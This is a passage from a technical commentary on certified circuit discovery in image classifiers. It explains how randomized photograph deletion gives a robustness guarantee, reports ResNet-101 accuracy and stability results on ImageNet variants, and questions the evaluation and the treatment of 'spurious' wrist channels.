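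They start from an ordinary method that scores every channel on photographs of a class and keeps the top fraction in each layer. They run it 1,000 times, each time deleting every photograph with probability $p=0.6$. A channel is in the certified circuit if the method selects it with a probability above $\tau=0.95$, which they estimate from these runs. If it is neither selected nor rejected that consistently, they leave it out as undecided. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the decision on every other channel would survive any

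$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of photographs. For these settings, $\log 0.55/\log 0.6\approx1.17$, so $r=1$. The guarantee covers a change to a single photograph. Stricter voting can't improve on this, because even $\tau=1$ gives only 1.36 before rounding down. Deleting nine tenths of the photographs in each run would raise $r$ to 5, but the basic method would then have little to work with unless the collection was large.

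The practical results go further than the guarantee. For 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, the researchers set all channels outside a class's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on photographs of that class:

| Photographs | Full network (%) | Ordinary circuit (%) | Certified circuit (%) | Channels kept, ordinary (%) | Channels kept, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 | 70 | 34 |
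| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because networks misclassify them) | 7 | 60 | 94 | 40 | 34 |

A third of the network does better than all of it, probably because the test includes only photographs of the circuit's own class. A network that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. Removing the channels that support other classes pushes the network in that direction, and in the ski-resort experiment this went so far that accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1 per cent. Bau and colleagues avoided the problem by including photographs of other scenes in their two-way test. The figures for certified circuits would be more informative if they came from a similar test.

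Stability held up better. When Anani and colleagues searched for the circuits again using photographs of the same classes from different distributions, the certified circuits generally overlapped with their originals more than the ordinary circuits did. The exception was ImageNet-O, where the overlap for both kinds varied widely from class to class.

For "digital watch", the certified channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the undecided ones respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard the hand and wrist channels as spurious and count their removal as an improvement. It is one for building a good watch detector, but it may be a mistake for explaining how ResNet-101 recognizes watches, because the network could well be using the wrist when there is one, just as ResNet-50 seems to use the hands that hold a violin. A channel that helps with only some photographs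 will be selected for some collections and not others, even though the network depends on it in those photographs. Removing only the wrist channels from the full network, then comparing how many watches it misses on wrists and on tables, would test this.
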